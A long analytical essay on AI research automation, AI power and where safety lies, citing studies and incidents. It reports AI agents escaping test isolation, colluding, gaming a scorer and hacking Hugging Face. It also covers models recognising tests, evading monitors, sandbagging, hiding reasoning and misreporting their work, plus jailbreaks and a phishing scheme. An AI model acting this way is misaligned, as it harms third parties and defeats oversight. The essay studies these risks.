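Eth and Davidson give the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, or four and a half months for four researchers. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finish in six weeks, and later doublings come even faster. If this pattern never broke, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

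Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, efficiency grows about 30-fold in ten months. The first doubling might be that quick because the automated workforce would be so large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one working day. That would equal the daily work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

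### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both triple every year, r is 1. Eth and Davidson report the following central estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The last column applies the formula above to them.

| Field | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
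| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Other estimates of r are similar. The economic model *GATE* (2025) uses a value of about 1.25 from earlier research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, but two of the three uncertainty ranges include values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate from these results that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed this high and nothing else slowed it.

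Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. They measured research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field, which is a crude proxy. More importantly, researchers had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from the added computing power, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower with computing power held fixed. For this reason, Eth and Davidson cut their own best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

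The later analysis *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. These percentages come from a simulation whose inputs are largely judgments, so they summarize informed opinion more than they measure anything.

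### Chips and training time

Twenty million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the answer depends on how easily research labor can replace computing power. An explosion is possible if the two are easy to swap, for example because cleverer researchers need fewer experiments. Otherwise, each advance in software would have to speed up later advances so much that even a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion. Historical data show no sign of that. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily labor replaces computing power were inconclusive.

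More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps little if experiments must be nearly as large as the newest models, because those models grow as efficiency improves. But OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones.

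Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest models. If every generation needed a three-month run, a company could train only four generations in sequence each year, however many researchers it had. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a company could use a 30-fold gain to train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

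### How much research AI does now

All of this describes what would happen after full automation. The best-known measure of how close AI is to that point comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this "time horizon" was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

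METR can no longer measure the best models' time horizons well because it has too few long tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and finding it requires enough tasks that are hard for the model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

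Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend and suggest that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting months. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. From 16 hours in March 2026, the length of task AI can complete would grow to about four working years by June 2028 if it doubled every three months, but to about six working weeks if it doubled every seven months.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share was about 1 percent early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, found no sustained doubling of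 the pace of AI progress.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The time a lawyer saves with a drafting tool is limited in the same way. Claude also helps with the remaining work, but many experiments take as long as before.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

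Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, and there has been no single breakthrough. But a rise from 1 to 26 percent in about half a year is faster than "gradual" suggests.

### Two rejected papers

AI companies have an interest in reporting impressive figures, and most independent tests use tasks that can be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credits. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

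They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers criticized their drafts dozens of times, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished early, with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

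Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan is also a co-author, so he and Kapoor both have a stake in the result, as they did in the reliability study. But reviewer bias doesn't explain why agents would leave half their budget unspent on a paper that fails their own reviews.

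The experiment is weaker evidence of how much agents speed up research under human direction. A company can let people choose the questions and judge the results while agents do the engineering. It can also assign agents problems with a clear score, such as training a small language model faster, where they have already beaten human experts. How much this matters depends on how much AI progress comes from such problems and how much comes from the judgment the agents lacked.

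### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is

r × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of software progress) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A model gains about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition holds if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

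One estimate of the actual gain is based on a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably gave engineers little or no help, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the threshold is uncertain too. In one estimate they cite, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains per point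 to keep rising.

Even a loop that sustains itself might last only a short time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Once that process needs almost no computing power, overall efficiency has nearly doubled and can barely rise further until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind.

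### An industry that needs no diffusion

The strongest reason to think automated research breaks the historical pattern is that AI companies are unlike the factories, hospitals and law firms that have been slow to adopt new technologies. A handful of companies do most of the leading research. Their work is almost entirely digital, and much of it has clear measures of success. They know more about AI than any other employer, and a lead in automation would give them a large advantage over their competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore expect AI research to be automated before most other work. A company can also use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained, without waiting for customers or regulators.

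AI could thus transform one small industry while the rest of the economy barely changes, and that industry could then produce much better systems for everyone else. If the new systems could learn a job by watching people do it, for instance, firms would have less need to redesign their procedures. AI researchers might also speed up the development of robots, including ones that make chips, which would ease the limit on computing power. The slow adoption of today's AI would then be a poor guide to the adoption of its successors, much as Patel argued about remote workers.

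Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits outside the AI system, such as drug trials and tacit knowledge, would remain even if AI automated AI research. They think societies will not and should not let AI developers quickly scale up experiments on people, and that AI may have to learn the work of each industry, and sometimes each firm, separately.

Chan and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and legal requirements take time. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while its effect on the economy grew slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term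 than an acceleration in both.

They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This fits the forecast of slow economic change, but it covers only the AI that firms already had. The argument about outside limits is better support because it also applies to future systems. It is strongest for medicine and construction and weakest for software, where an AI system can build and test a product entirely on a computer.

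Slow adoption of AI might even slow AI research. AI companies need more and more chips, and they may run out of money to buy them if customers don't spend enough on AI. Local opposition to data centers can also slow research, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. But investors currently fund much of the spending because they expect future profits, so research can advance well ahead of adoption as long as they remain confident.

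If AI that automates AI research breaks the pattern, the usual economic statistics will capture little of the change, because AI companies use their newest systems internally first. Better evidence would include how much of their research budgets these companies spend on people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish these figures. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring companies to report such information.

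## Whether capability gives an AI system power

Even if automated research produces far more capable AI systems, they will not necessarily be more powerful. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, tools and access. Its power to change its environment also depends on whether people give it those things. For example, a model that could run a bank well has no power over a bank that denies it access.

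In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control in two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then lets them escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, so they think people have to prevent one of these steps. Holders of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep an extremely capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and want to keep AI systems from gaining enough power to escape control.

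### Why people might keep the upper hand

Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool. They therefore compare an AI system with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the system alone is more intelligent than those people.

Chess is an exception, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

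They also argue that many tasks have "irreducible error", a limit set by chance, and that people already perform close to it. Forecasting shows what this means. A common measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

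p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If an event has probability p, no forecaster can get an expected squared error below p(1 − p). For an event with a 70 percent chance of happening, someone who says 70 percent will have an average error of 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent will have 0.22. Even an AI system that knew the exact odds would barely beat a decent human forecaster. But the odds depend on what the forecaster knows. If an AI system read every local newspaper and could justifiably say 90 percent, its expected error would drop to 0.09. Some of the error that looks irreducible may exist only because people can't read that much.

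Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, separates the two for a different reason. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Stalin held great power without being the most intelligent person who ever lived, and Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. A reader replied that an AI system might not need people's trust if thousands of copies of it could work together. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, which would still give AI systems a great deal of power.

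### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extreme ways to control AI. Alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI system itself. Human approval of every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so people either start approving things without looking or lose out to a less careful competitor. Engineers already use many methods that fall between these extremes. If a company let an AI agent pay its invoices, for example, it could combine several of them:

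- Auditors test the agent on old invoices before the company relies on it, and again at regular intervals.
- Monitoring software alerts an employee to anything unusual, such as a large payment to a new supplier.
- A fail-safe stops all payments if the agent malfunctions.
- Under the principle of least privilege, the agent can use one bank account and nothing else.
- The bank holds each payment for a day, so that staff can reverse it.

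Most of these methods work whether or not the agent has the right goals, though audits are less useful if an agent behaves better in tests than in use. The methods also depend on people to set the limits correctly and respond to the alerts.

### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, based on their view of human abilities, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

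The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

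The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
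|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, so people apparently did not filter out false ones.

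In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

None of this tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People can change an opinion without giving anything up, and many give small sums to charity without any persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

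But the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have beaten world-class debaters by half. Narayanan and Kapoor make an allowance for minor human limits such as impatience, so they might answer that AI won only by typing faster. However, no political campaign has a reason to slow its chatbot down to human speed. People can use AI too, but that helps only if the person being persuaded has an AI system to check the claims.

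An AI system could also gain power through persuasion without getting anyone to act against their own interests. If it convinced an engineer that its request for more access was routine, he would grant it, thinking he was just doing his job.

The forecasting prediction remains unsettled. Tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions could test it. To refute it, an AI system would have to beat trained forecasters, preferably in teams, on geopolitical questions. Beating the average entrant, or winning on questions about sports and share prices, would not be enough. Luck also makes small differences hard to detect. In the example above, the forecaster who says 70 percent would need to answer about 340 independent questions before their lead reached twice its standard error. Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "meaningfully", so a small but well-established lead might not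 settle the question.

### Access that nobody granted

The methods of control above depend on people deciding what an AI system can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

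Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They started looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

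Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

Newport warns in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. This is a good reason to doubt claims about the agents' motives, but the evidence that they broke into Hugging Face doesn't depend on their written reasoning.

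OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the models lacked the safeguards of its public products, and that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. This is reassuring about the products, but the incident counts against the premise that AI's effects come from deployment, because the agents harmed another company before anyone had decided to deploy them. It also counts against the claim that capability doesn't by itself give power, because the agents used their hacking skills to get access that nobody had meant to give them.

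Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary controls failed because OpenAI applied them badly. The isolation had gaps. An OpenAI team also noticed "disallowed internet access" by agents a month before the attack but took no decisive action, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Better isolation and a faster response might have prevented the attack without any progress in alignment.

The agents' power was also limited. They broke into a company's servers, which is far from controlling an economy or a government. They found little that helped them fool the scorer. The attack lost momentum on July 12, after many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified.

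This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. People have to build and maintain the limits outside an AI system, and those limits have to withstand agents that look for gaps. Institutions being slow to grant access is not enough. Together, the agents also achieved things that the investigators think even long-running agents of similar ability could not have achieved alone. They had no authority over any person but didn't need it, because other agents were willing to help. Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

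### Power that people hand over

AI systems can gain power without seizing it if people give it to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a series of small improvements in AI. This could happen without a sudden jump in capability and without AI systems plotting to take over. Because the danger arises through slow adoption, a slow pace doesn't protect against it.

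"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. If AI replaced most workers, households would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

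A government that got its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their people. If AI also replaced soldiers and police officers, a ruler would no longer have to worry that they might refuse an order.

Culture might change in a similar way. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out with the communities that adopted them. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human followers.

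Competition drives people's loss of influence, because a company or country that insists on close human oversight may fall behind one that doesn't. Trying to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but then people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. The economy might boom throughout, which would make the loss of influence harder to notice. In the most extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

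Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument when they say that companies requiring human approval of every action may lose out to less careful ones. They expect other kinds of oversight to survive because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That is plausible for an agent that pays the wrong invoices, since its owner loses the money. But a company that replaces its staff with AI that works well has made no mistake from its own point of view. If thousands of companies do the same, workers lose influence even though every system does what its owner wants, and market pressure to avoid errors doesn't prevent it.

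Some evidence already suggests that companies give up human oversight when AI produces more than people can check. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes. But code is easier to correct than most important decisions, and the company's managers could still reverse the policy.

A stronger reply is that people may remain necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to move to tasks that AI can't do, including supervising AI. If so, companies and governments would still depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do those tasks too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

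Gradual change also gives people time to protect their influence while they still have it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which makes the comparison with oil states less discouraging. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment, but they suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the remedy in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

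Narayanan and Kapoor would probably support many of these measures because they worry about inequality and the concentration of power, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Whether they are right depends largely on whether people can still reverse the change once their work is no longer needed.

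## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its deployment

AI companies do much of their safety work on the model itself. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, then have testers try to get around the refusals (red teaming). Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that this work can prevent only some harms, because a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it.

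Safety engineers in older industries already assess a system for the specific conditions in which it will be used. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model might do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

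### Phishing, one innocent request at a time

Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password. His software asks an AI model to summarize employees' social media profiles, then to pick out the people who reveal the most about themselves, and then to write one of them an email about an urgent project deadline. A recruiter or an advertiser might make the same requests. The danger lies in the web page the email links to, which isn't part of any request, and in the plan that connects the requests, which exists only in the criminal's software.

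Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A developer could supply more context, for instance by letting the model read users' files to judge their intentions. But anyone who hacked the system could steal those files, and the model would have far more access than it needs for a task such as writing an email. They conclude that the main defenses have to be downstream, where the attack happens. Against phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings about malicious websites, and staff training.

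Narayanan and Kapoor consider this limit inherent. Better training might stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, but this criminal doesn't need one, and a propagandist might not either. They cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could do a lot of damage.

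The phishing example is less convincing at its last step, where the attacker uses the stolen passwords to exploit people's accounts. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of the individual tasks is inherently malicious. A security firm might take this step with the owner's permission, but many of the people who ask for help with it are probably criminals.

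### When refusing is worth the cost

A model can reduce misuse without knowing anyone's intentions, provided that refusing everyone who makes a certain kind of request does more good than harm. Suppose a fraction m of these requests are malicious, refusing a malicious one prevents harm H on average, and refusing an honest one costs C. Refusing them all is worthwhile if

m × H > (1 − m) × C

If one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, each refusal of a phishing request must prevent 9,999 times as much harm as turning away an honest user causes to justify refusing them all. Refusing to write emails fails this test. Refusing to explain how to make a virus more contagious could pass it, because a pandemic is so much worse than delaying a biologist's work. But a refusal prevents little harm if the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of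 a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Refusals are therefore most useful for a small set of unusually dangerous requests.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They also listed nonconsensual intimate images until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person depicted consented. They corrected the essay but added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff. They thereby concede that a safeguard in the model can be useful even when the model lacks context.

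Some models also have more context now than a chatbot had in 2024. An agent that carries out a whole attack has the context to connect the steps, unless the attacker divides them between accounts. The company that runs the model can see even more, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to judge an account from hundreds of requests than to judge a single request. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes combining both kinds of judgment by having the model refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model needs only the flag, not the user's files, so giving it more context need not create a large new security risk. But a developer can't flag the users of an open-weight model, because they can run it on their own computers.

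Model safeguards have also become harder to break. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had got around the safeguards of every model they tested, but that some now took hours of expert work instead of minutes. That much work might discourage an amateur but not a government's hackers. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that alignment creates "friction against casual threat actors" and can't be the main defense.

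Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. For misuse, the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor never called safeguards in models useless.

### The asteroid and the paperclips

The phishing argument assumes the user hides his intentions from the model. It doesn't apply to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. A misaligned agent might have all the context it needs and do harm anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that their argument was mainly about misuse and applied less strongly to other failures. A year later, in the Knight essay, they argued that the main defense against misalignment is also downstream of the model, because secure infrastructure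 protects against a hostile AI system as well as a hostile person.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might provide the answer. For example, in early 2025 astronomers estimated a 2 percent chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements could settle which. By contrast, an analyst who gives a 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade can't settle the matter by measuring more carefully, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

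A speculative risk in this sense can still be likely or urgent. If a mission to deflect YR4 had needed to launch before astronomers could measure its path again, a 2 percent chance of impact would have been as good a reason to launch as a 2 percent chance of any equally bad event. The distinction is a good argument for research, but it justifies waiting only if the research will give an answer before the harm occurs.

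In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of such a catastrophe may be zero because of how organizations adopt technology. They argue that nobody would give such a system the opportunity. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to behave well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones, so one that takes orders too literally would fail early.

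### Tests that a model can recognize

This argument is strong for systems that fail whether or not anyone is watching, but weaker for a system that behaves well because it recognizes a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that a model's rate of recognizing tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run.

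How much test recognition weakens the evidence for a model's safety depends on how many tests the model recognizes. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behavior, the formula for driverless cars gives a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.3 percent. If the model recognized 20.6 percent of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 794 count as evidence, and the limit rises to 0.38 percent. If it recognized 99 percent, only ten tests count, and the limit is 26 percent.

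Recognizing a fifth of the tests could do more than a little damage, because those tests probably aren't like the rest. The most important tests may be the easiest to recognize, since they offer a model an opportunity that real users rarely do, such as a way to copy itself to an outside server. Researchers also usually detect recognition from what the model writes, so they can miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

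Practical experience partly supports the idea of earning trust in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small group of staff using a model built for long tasks found failures, though only after the company's formal tests had missed them. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

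Early stages can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the following month that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi faults OpenAI for judging the model's intent only at the start. He thinks developers should reassess a long task whenever the agent gains a new ability, because a system that was safe an hour earlier may have become unsafe.

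Commentators disagree about what caused the attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook case of misalignment, in which training that rewards success produces agents that pursue it in unintended ways. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI's neglect of "very basic engineering practices" and says the company benefits from talk of machines with intentions. Both explanations can be right, since better isolation wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do.

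Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this kind of behavior. They describe an AI system that learned to steer a racing boat in circles, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They expected that in the real world, agents trained this way would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". The agents in July were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company and gained little by it.

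### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already deceive people to some extent. They regard this as an engineering problem that developers have to work on throughout development and deployment. People checking a model for deception have some advantages over it. They can examine its internal workings, use other AI systems to help, and add defenses outside the model in case they miss something.

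Some later evidence supports the case for safeguards outside the model. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack with a new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolation and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system was running in September when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence, because in the replay OpenAI already knew what had happened.

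Monitoring is harder if a model conceals its plans. To monitor a model, developers rely heavily on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra controls this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

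OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evasion occurred when testers had asked for it, so it is more evidence that Astra can evade than that it tends to. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra reveals less there.

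Some outside experts worry more about Astra's successors. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes these experts' fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. It is reasonable to call deception an engineering problem, but progress in AI doesn't always make that problem easier to solve. A company under competitive pressure may adopt a more efficient design even if it makes deception harder to detect.

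### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been less honest with users about what it had done and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. For misalignment, safety is at least partly a property of the model, because replacing Astra with its successor in the same product would have changed the risk.

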